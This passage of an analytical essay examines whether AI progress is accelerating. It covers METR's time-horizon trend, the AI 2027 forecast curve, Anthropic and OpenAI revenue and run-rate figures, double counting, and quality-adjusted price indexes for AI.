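A better method cannot make a fit reliable if the early data points are partly guesses, because smooth guesses about the distant past make a smooth curve more likely to fit. A fair test would have fixed the historical series before anyone ran the model, fitted the curve to data up to, say, 1950, and checked its predictions against data from the decades since.

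### The length of tasks that AI can do

One of the most disputed curves in AI tracks the 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length at which each system succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, this is about four minutes.

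METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential trend, which is a straight line on a log chart, because it fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. The researchers rejected an S-curve because they had seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

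The slope of the line depends on its start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days from 2023 onwards. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had already estimated about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. So progress has sped up, but the growth rate could have risen once or could still be rising.

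Whether the growth rate is rising makes a large difference to forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a curve for the length of coding tasks AI can complete, in which each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.4 and the one after that 2.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than 27 months. Over the same 27 months, steady four-month doublings would multiply the task length by about 100.

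In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the scenario's forecast barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. The sum above has the same flaw, since the 27 months depend only on the 4 months and the 15%. A system that can do one-second tasks would reach infinitely long tasks on the same day as one that can do one-day tasks. Titotal also thought that AI 2027 gave too little reason for expecting the doublings to shorten.

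The published curve was at least testable. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter noted that the curve reached four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter called strong evidence against the super-exponential model. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of the year, reached about 42 minutes.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In February, METR, where Cotra works, estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. The jump in measured horizons made faster growth more plausible, but an interval that wide is consistent with almost any of the curves.

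*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, fitted a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve to the trend in ability in METR's newer data, and all four fitted about equally well. The straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon, reached tasks of 125 years in July 2032 on average. The quadratic reached them in December 2029, and the S-curve almost never did. The post also fitted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the estimated date stayed close to the one assumed at the start. A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the early years badly.

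The formula for the variance of c implies that measurement error can hide a large acceleration. A note by METR (2026) puts the error bars on time horizons at about a factor of 2 in each direction, so s is about 0.35. Suppose a new leading model appears every two months for two years, and the horizon starts out doubling every four months. The doubling time would have to fall to less than two months by the end for the acceleration to reach two standard errors. Errors shared by all the models, such as a wrong estimate of how long a task takes people, do less harm because they mostly shift the whole line up or down. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that such errors could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 while changing the doubling time by less than 10%. A shared bias that grows with task length might do more harm, for instance if METR gave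 its harder tasks to stronger engineers.

Epoch AI got a clearer result by starting in 2023 and including the period before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three of its four measures had accelerated, including METR's horizon. Across those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

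One steepening is good evidence against a single exponential since 2023, but weak evidence that the growth rate will keep rising. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expects progress to slow again. It attributes much of the gain to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, it can no longer grow faster than the budget does.

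### Does the curve measure the right thing?

Even a perfect record of time horizons would face Felten's objection that the shape of a curve depends on its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 post, applies this objection to AI ability in general. Task length offers an agreed unit, but successive doublings of it need not be equal gains in ability.

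Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Outside this range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' estimated ability instead of their horizons, they got nearly the same chart as METR, so the overall trend holds. But they see no reason why the relationship should stay linear for tasks longer than those in METR's set, and the forecasts depend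 on those longer tasks.

METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and added the last model to its original chart in May 2026. Its newer work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI systems useful.

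Data from inside AI companies have also led to conflicting conclusions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for real work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve is more than 110 times too high compared with either company's figures. A difference in level need not mean a difference in growth, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz looks at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, while Naam looks at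 how long a task AI can finish reliably. If they are, a single curve would be a poor measure of AI progress.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI published it for 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to its logarithm, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its initial training runs larger, and that fixing the problem let it benefit from two years of delayed research and unused computing power at once. If so, the faster decline is partly a catch-up and should slow. There are only a few months of data after the break, too few to test this explanation.

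### What to fix in advance

Most of these disputes are about choices that people made after seeing the data. For task horizons, a fair test would have required choosing in advance the success rate, the start date, the rule for which models count, the curves to compare and the date for judging the result. It would also have required a plan for what to do if the tasks became too easy to measure the best models, as they did in 2026.

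Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster AI progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when AI progress runs, or is expected to run, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks progress has already crossed it, while Anthropic says only that it "may imminently" do so. Anthropic fixed the number in advance but not how to measure progress, so people can still disagree about whether progress has reached it. A single doubling of speed, with no further rise, would also meet the threshold.

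Suppose someone predicts that the quarterly growth rate of AI revenue will rise by 0.02 each quarter, and that lasting shocks to revenue are about 10% a quarter. They could name the source of the figures and commit to using the next 12 quarters. An estimated rise above 0.019 per quarter would then count against constant growth, and one below 0.001 would count against the prediction. An estimate between those values would not count against either. Such an inconclusive result would occur more than four times in ten, whichever was true, but almost never with 20 quarters of data.

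## Reading the revenue of AI companies

Revenue provides the quickest hard evidence of how fast AI's value is growing, with new figures every few weeks. It is measured in dollars, so nobody disputes the scale. But it leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, and because it is not adjusted for price changes, falling prices can hide a rise in use. The series is also short. OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) have the most closely watched figures, and both sold very little before 2023.

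### Run-rate revenue and reported revenue

AI companies usually announce run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The simplest method is to multiply the latest month by twelve. Anthropic's method has two parts. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted it in May from a Reuters column that relied on an unnamed source, and Anthropic's later filings use the same formula:

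run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees for the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

Customers pay usage fees for each piece of text that a model reads or writes. Multiplying the fees from the latest 28 days by thirteen gives a run rate for 364 days. Every such period has the same length and contains four weekends, so differences between months don't affect the result. If you multiply the latest month by twelve instead, a company that sells the same amount every day has an 11% higher run rate in October than in February.

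The formula still magnifies anything unusual in the 28 days. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts usage fees at 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one customer spent an extra $500 million on a one-off project in October, the run rate would rise by $6.5 billion. Anthropic itself cautions that the figure is not a forecast, that nobody independent has verified it and that holidays can move it (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The figure can also include fees from customers later found to have broken Anthropic's rules, who brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra.

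Reported revenue is what a company earned over a past quarter or year under accounting rules. Anthropic had to publish its revenue before selling shares to the public in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Auditors check the annual accounts, but Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026).

Annual revenue and run rate differ widely when a company grows quickly. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, but its run rate at the end of that year was about $9 billion, according to a company announcement that Willison (2026) quotes. The two measures also grew at different rates. The run rate rose ninefold during 2025, while revenue for the year was twelve times the 2024 figure, according to a Reuters report that Dina (2026) summarises in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

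Comparing annualized quarterly revenue with run rate can make growth seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, which is 19% higher. But Ehsan calculates that the run rate was already about $71 billion at the end of September, so it grew 14% in October.

OpenAI's figures mostly reach the public through the press. Its audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI may calculate its run rate differently from Anthropic, so a difference of a few per cent between the two companies' run rates means little.

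### Seven quarters at Anthropic

Anthropic's filings, together with one earlier leak, give seven quarters of reported revenue.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of previous quarter | Growth rate (change in log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 2.1 | 0.74 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 2.4 | 0.89 |
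| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

Two of these figures come from subtraction. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $2.545 billion in the first nine months, which leaves $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. The first quarter is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters. Fortune (2026) reported the second-quarter figure, $787 million, from documents that Anthropic had shown to investors. The resulting first-half total agrees with the $1.2 billion in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

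Most reports compare a quarter with the one before it or with the same quarter a year earlier, so the fourth quarter of 2025 is easy to leave out. Without it, we can only calculate an average growth rate of 0.62 a quarter from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. The next rate is 0.89, so growth seems to climb steadily before it drops. With the fourth quarter included, the rates are 0.39, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.38. The growth rate more than doubled at the start of 2026, stayed high for one more quarter and then fell to about its earlier level.

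The verdict on acceleration depends on the window:

| Window | Growth rates | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 2025 | 0.74, 0.56, 0.39 | Steady slowdown |
| Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | 0.39, 0.84, 0.89 | Super-exponential growth |
| Q1 to Q3 2026 | 0.89, 0.38 | Sharp slowdown |
| Each 2026 quarter against the same quarter of 2025 | 2.5, 2.7, 2.5 a year | Roughly exponential growth |

The last row means that revenue was between 12 and 15 times its level of a year earlier in all three quarters. A straight line fitted to all six quarterly growth rates falls by 0.01 a quarter, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.17 to a rise of 0.16. The seven quarters of revenue therefore fit a rising, falling or constant growth rate about equally well.

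### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Before Anthropic published its accounts, *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) combined leaked quarterly revenue with a July run rate of $65 billion and concluded that sales had barely grown from July to September. We can now repeat this calculation with better figures. If the run rate was $65 billion in July and $71 billion in September, the quarter's total implies about $66 billion in August. Sales were flat in August, then rose by roughly 8% in September and by 14% in October.

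Quarterly revenue will be slow to show this recovery. If sales keep growing by 14% a month, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $23.4 billion, a growth rate of 0.32. The third quarter's rate was higher, at 0.38, even though monthly growth was much slower in the summer. To match it, sales would have to grow by about 20% a month in November and December. The third quarter's rate overstates growth during the summer because most of the spring's growth happened before the quarter began.

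At least five explanations are in circulation, and some are easier to check than others.

Price cuts explain only a small part of Anthropic's slowdown. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's estimate that discounts and cheaper new models took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. With that money added back, the growth rate would have been 0.42 instead of 0.38. The rate fell by 0.51 from the second quarter, so price cuts directly account for less than a tenth of the fall. The true share is probably smaller, since lower prices also attract extra use.

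A shortage of computing power is more plausible. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. Companies rarely pay extra for capacity they don't need, so demand probably exceeded what Anthropic had planned for. But the company did get a lot of capacity. Sacra's figures imply that its spending on computing rose by nearly 80% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose by 47%. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, and some of the computing is used for research rather than for customers.

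Anthropic's rivals gained ground. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion after a slower period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its revenue from business customers, Anthropic's strongest market, doubled in one quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Blodget also mentions cheaper Chinese models.

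If customers had only moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the two companies' combined revenue would have kept growing at the same rate. Instead, its growth rate fell from at least 0.47 in the second quarter to about 0.39 in the third, unless OpenAI's revenue shrank in the second quarter. Switching between the two companies therefore cannot be the whole explanation. How much combined growth slowed depends on OpenAI's first-quarter revenue.

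Saturation would matter most for the long run. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products is close to its ceiling. The 14% rise in October counts against this, as does the growth in contracted revenue that Anthropic has yet to earn, from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. Neither is strong evidence, because one month can mislead and the contracts cover less than a quarter's worth of sales. Anthropic warns that growth in its run rate will slow, perhaps sharply.

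The fifth explanation is a summer lull. It fits a flat August followed by a recovery, but there is only one earlier summer to compare, and that year growth kept falling into the autumn.

The explanations predict different things for the next year:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Price cuts | The amount of text that the models process grows much faster than revenue |
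| Computing shortage | Growth recovers as new data centres open, and Anthropic needs fewer expensive short-term contracts |
| Rivals | Anthropic's share of sales falls while the industry's total keeps its pace |
| Saturation | Growth stays slow even with ample capacity, existing customers stop raising their spending, and rivals slow down too |
| Summer lull | Growth dips again next August and recovers by October |

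OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. OpenAI had gained quickly in the third quarter, then stalled just as Anthropic recovered. This fits Sacra's observation that many companies use both suppliers and shift work between them as each releases a better model. If that is what happened, neither company's revenue alone is a good guide to demand for AI.

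### The two companies together

Adding the companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. *An update on AI’s most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI's newsletter, reports that the combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, a factor of 3.5 in about eight months. This is the best evidence in the revenue data that the growth rate is rising.

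Part of the acceleration would have happened even if neither company's growth had sped up, because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. Anthropic's run rate went from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. If the combined total grew exactly fourfold, OpenAI's went from $6.5 billion to $21 billion. Another year at the same two rates would have taken Anthropic to $81 billion and OpenAI to $68 billion, raising combined growth from fourfold to about fivefold.

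Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October, two months ahead of that schedule, so its growth did speed up. OpenAI's run rate grew by a factor of about 2.4 in the first eleven months of 2026, compared with at least 3.2 in 2025, so its growth slowed. Their combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, 4.4 times its level at the start of the year. Growth over the whole of 2026 will therefore probably be faster than in 2025, although most of the speed-up came before August. The combined run rate grew by about 17% a month until then and by roughly 10% a month afterwards.

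You and Bye compare the surge of 2026 with the one that followed the launch of ChatGPT. Before the launch, OpenAI's language models earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI's run rate then grew more than tenfold to reach $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. In late 2025 programming tools became good enough to work on long tasks by themselves, which may have set off a second surge of the same kind. If so, growth should slow again until AI becomes good enough to open another large market. The third-quarter slowdown fits this explanation, but also the others above.

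In the longer run, the question is whether revenue comes from progress or from diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and tasks. Diffusion usually slows after some years. Progress can keep raising revenue as long as the models improve and each improvement starts a new wave of adoption. The two are hard to separate in company accounts. For example, according to Sacra, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. They may be paying for abilities that did not exist a year ago, or they may be giving an old tool to more of their staff.

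Revenue cannot keep growing at this pace for long without changing the whole economy. If it triples every year, $105 billion becomes $315 billion after one year, $8.5 trillion after four and about $77 trillion after six. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. You and Bye conclude from this extrapolation, which they do not treat as a forecast, that either the growth of AI revenue slows within about six years or AI will have reshaped the economy by then. Super-exponential growth would reach the limit sooner. If revenue tripled in the first year, quadrupled in the second, quintupled in the third, and so on, it would pass today's world output in the fifth year.

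The same limit makes a purely statistical test of Anthropic's revenue impractical. The quarterly growth rates scatter by about 0.25 around their average. If that continues, a true rise in the growth rate of 0.02 a quarter will take about five years of data to reach two standard errors. At its average growth rate so far, Anthropic's revenue would be larger than the present world economy after about three years. Long before then, either a slowdown or a visible transformation of the economy would have settled the question.

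### Counting the same dollar more than once

Customers switching between suppliers doesn't distort a total for the whole AI industry, but such a total can count the same spending more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a programming tool. The company that makes the tool pays Anthropic $60 for the use of Claude, Anthropic pays Amazon $40 for computing power, and Amazon spends $25 of that on chips from Nvidia. Together, the four companies report $225 of AI revenue, although the customer spent only $100.

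To count each dollar once, we can add up only what final customers pay. We can also take each company's sales, subtract what it pays other companies in the chain, and add up the results. In the example, the second method gives 40 + 20 + 15 + 25 = $100, the same as the first.

Double counting distorts the growth rate only when its extent changes. If the industry's reported total goes from 1.5 times final spending to twice final spending over a year, it grows by a third even if final spending stays flat. Double counting can also shrink, which makes growth look slower. Sacra notes that Cursor, a popular programming tool, now offers a model built on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Cursor's users switch from Claude to that model, Anthropic's revenue falls even if they pay Cursor the same amount.

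Exponential View, a research newsletter cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Before comparing that with the two companies' $105 billion, readers should check whether the larger figure includes money that software companies pass on to those two. If it does, the rest of the market is smaller than the difference suggests.

When one company sells another's product, reported revenue also depends on the accounting method. If Amazon sells $100 of access to Claude and keeps $20, Anthropic could report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross accounting) or $80 of revenue (net accounting). The choice affects comparisons between companies more than it affects growth rates, but a company that switched from net to gross would report a jump in revenue without selling more.

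### Investors who are also suppliers and customers

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and offer Claude to their own cloud customers. In mid-2026 PitchBook (2026) described them as Anthropic's largest investors and largest sources of revenue. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, a major investor. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services in 2025.

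An investment in an AI company can return to the investor as revenue. If Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's computers, Amazon's cloud revenue rises by $10 billion even though no outside customer has bought anything. Ehsan makes this point about Amazon and Google, and adds that it is hard to tell how much of their cloud sales growth would exist without the investments. Their cloud revenue is therefore weaker evidence of demand for AI than it appears.

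Anthropic's revenue is less exposed, because money from investors does not count as sales. It would be inflated only if investors bought its services partly to support the value of their shares. That was a real concern in 2025, when two customers accounted for almost a quarter of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers accounted for about the same share. Even in the worst case, where we exclude all five, the other customers paid about $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly ten times Anthropic's total revenue a year earlier.

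## Correcting for falling prices

Even a revenue total free of double counting leaves out the fall in AI prices, which lets the quantity of AI that customers buy grow much faster than what they spend. In log terms:

growth rate of quantity = growth rate of spending + rate at which the price falls

Growth in the quantity of AI can therefore speed up because spending grows faster or because prices fall faster, and any error in the price series carries over to the estimate of that growth. In most estimates, the price term is two or three times as large as the spending term, so the choice of price index matters more than the choice of revenue figures.

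### How to build a price index for AI

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Statistical agencies track software prices by following each product from month to month and averaging the changes. For AI, this matched-model method misses most of the fall in prices, because companies that keep their models private usually leave a model's price alone, then launch a better model at about the same price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Neither model's price changed, so a matched-model index shows no fall, although buyers got a better product for the same money.

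Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared two price indexes using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Over 2025 and 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.10 a year in log terms, or about 10%, while the quality-adjusted index fell by 0.73 a year, or about half.

The official price index for computer chips had the same problem. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel reported in 2018 that Intel had largely stopped cutting the prices of its older processors when new ones came out. Because the index compared prices of the same model over time, it then showed prices barely falling. This made it look as if the technology had slowed down, although chips were still improving quickly.

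A quality-adjusted index holds performance fixed, usually as a score on a benchmark (a standard test). For every month, we find the cheapest model that reaches the score, whoever makes it. Suppose the cheapest model scoring 50% costs $10 per million tokens in January, $6 in February and $3 in March. In February a new model becomes the first to score 70%, at $20, and in March another reaches that score for $10. From January to February we can compare only the price of a 50% score, which fell to 0.6 of its old level. From February to March the prices of both scores halved. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so by this index the price of AI fell by 70% in two months.

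When prices at different levels fall at different rates, the index has to weight the price changes. A Fisher index calculates the overall change twice, once using the first month's purchases as weights and once using the second month's, and takes the geometric mean of the two results.

The launch of the 70% model did not itself affect the index, because nobody could buy that performance in January. Excluding new levels of performance when they launch keeps an expensive new model from looking like inflation, but it also leaves out whatever buyers gain when AI can do something for the first time.

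### The Bank of Canada estimate

Korinek and McKelvey make the most ambitious use of such an index in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper. They start from projections of the electricity that AI uses in US data centres, convert these into working hours for each type of chip, and multiply the hours by the chip's hourly rent. This puts spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assume that about half of the computing goes to inference (running models for users) and half to training and research, but there is hardly any data on the split.

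For inference, they apply the chained method to the cheapest prices in each performance tier, using data from Demirer and colleagues. The price per token falls by about 97% a year, a factor of 35. But models' answers to benchmark questions also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so a buyer needs more tokens for the same job. Dividing 35 by 2.2 shows that the price of the same job falls by a factor of about 16, or 94%, a year. For training, they use an earlier estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

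| Yearly growth, United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Quality-adjusted output grew about 24-fold in each of the two years, a log growth rate of 3.17 per year. This is far faster than anything in national accounts, but the rate is nearly constant, so these figures show exponential rather than super-exponential growth.

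Korinek and McKelvey describe the price fall as a trend, and their published figures imply that they used the same rate for 2024 and 2025. Dividing the growth of quality-adjusted inference by the growth of spending gives 15.9 in both years. For training, output per unit of computing rises by a factor of 2.83 in both years. If the method assumes that prices fall at a fixed rate, output can accelerate only if spending or computing capacity does. The electricity projections date from 2024, so even the steady growth of spending in 2025 is partly a forecast. The paper is evidence that AI output is growing very fast, but it cannot show whether price declines are speeding up.

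Their cross-check, which estimates worldwide spending from chip sales, shows growth slowing markedly, from 291% in 2024 to 166% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey regard the two methods as broadly in agreement after allowing for the difference in geography. That may be true of the amounts, but the methods give different results for how the growth rate changed.

The headline figure of 2,290% also depends on the averaging method. It is the simple average of 3,798% and 782%. A Fisher index, which the paper uses in its other calculations, would give about 1,750% in both years.

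### AI GDP and the growth that official figures might miss

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called AI GDP. They picture all the data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and human labour, sells AI services to the mainland, and invests in new models. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025 this is about $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It consists of $110 billion of training plus $164 billion of AI services, minus $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour.

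In 2023 prices, however, AI GDP rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about the size of the whole US economy. The 2025 figure is absurd if taken literally, because it values the AI output of 2025 at 2023 prices, and people would have bought far less at those prices. The yearly growth rates, 2,600% and 2,658%, are again almost equal.

If all the quality gains passed straight into final output, real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher than officially measured in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The gap doubled because AI made up a larger share of the economy, while AI's own growth rate hardly changed.

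Korinek and McKelvey call these figures an upper bound and give several reasons to doubt that the true figure is close to it. Most AI output is an input to other products, and economists know little about how much better those products become. Users often run a powerful model on a simple job, or use AI for tasks where it helps only a little. Earlier research on computers and the internet found that statisticians missed some growth, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey are warning about a future in which AI replaces labour, since gains from earlier technologies always had to pass through human workers. They do not claim that AI moves the headline figures much today.

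### Why estimates of the price fall differ

Altman's second observation was that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Published estimates range from about twofold to several hundredfold a year, mostly because they measure the prices of different things.

Early estimates tracked the price per token. Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching set performance levels on six benchmarks fell, and found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold per year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. The fastest declines had occurred in the most recent year, so there was little data to show whether they would last.

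Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced the whole benchmark run instead, multiplying the tokens each model used by their prices. This matters for reasoning models, which may have a lower price per token but use many more tokens. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start in April 2024, after the first rapid price cuts. They found that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among models that were the best value when they appeared. Across all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of 2.

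Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the yearly fall at 7-fold to 10-fold for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a hard science exam fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. By their comparison, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

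| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (earlier) | Tokens from a model that matches a milestone | 9 to 900 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Cheapest token of GPT-4 quality | About 32 times (1,000 times in two years) |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest token in each tier, adjusted for longer answers | 16 times |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13 times |
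| Gundlach and colleagues | Full cost of running a benchmark, best-value models | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Posted token prices across the market, at constant quality | 2 times |

The price of the cheapest model always falls faster than that of the average one, which probably explains much of the gap between the bottom row and the rest. The higher figures are right for a buyer who switches models as soon as a cheaper one appears, but most firms don't do that. In Microsoft's data, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms used a single model in any given month.

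Growth in computing capacity provides a check on the 16-fold figure. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures, computing capacity grows about threefold a year and quality-adjusted inference grows 39-fold. If half of all computing goes to inference every year, each unit of computing must deliver about 12.5 times as much inference as the year before. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly gain from better algorithms at about threefold, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition. Combined with the growth in computing capacity, that gain would have increased inference output about ninefold. Lower profit margins may explain some of the remaining fall in prices. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices partly reflect subsidies. Korinek and McKelvey assume that profit margins stayed about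 the same, and if margins shrank, their figures overstate the growth of output.

### One spending series, three growth rates

Suppose that spending on AI grows 2.4-fold every year, from $10 billion to $24 billion, $58 billion and $138 billion. Three of the published price declines then give very different quantities:

| Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in quantity | Quantity after three years (start = 1) |
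|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 times | 1,728 |
| 13 times | 31 times | 30,371 |
| 16 times | 38 times | 56,623 |

After three years the highest estimate is 33 times the lowest, although all three use the same sales. This hardly matters when testing for super-exponential growth, because each row has a constant growth rate. An inaccurate deflator (the price index that turns spending into quantity) can make the estimated growth rate badly wrong without affecting whether growth appears to accelerate, as long as the error in the rate is constant over time.

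Trouble starts when the rate of price decline changes, or appears to.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady spending:** growth in spending | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Fall in price | 5 times | 9 times | 13 times |
| Growth in quantity | 12 times | 21.6 times | 31.2 times |
| **Accelerating spending:** growth in spending | 2 times | 3 times | 4.5 times |
| Fall in price | 13.5 times | 9 times | 6 times |
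| Growth in quantity | 27 times | 27 times | 27 times |

Only quantity grows super-exponentially in the upper case, and only spending does in the lower case. Combining a 5-fold price decline for 2024 from one study with a 13-fold decline for 2025 from another would create an acceleration of 0.96 in log terms, which is more than the growth rate of spending (0.88).

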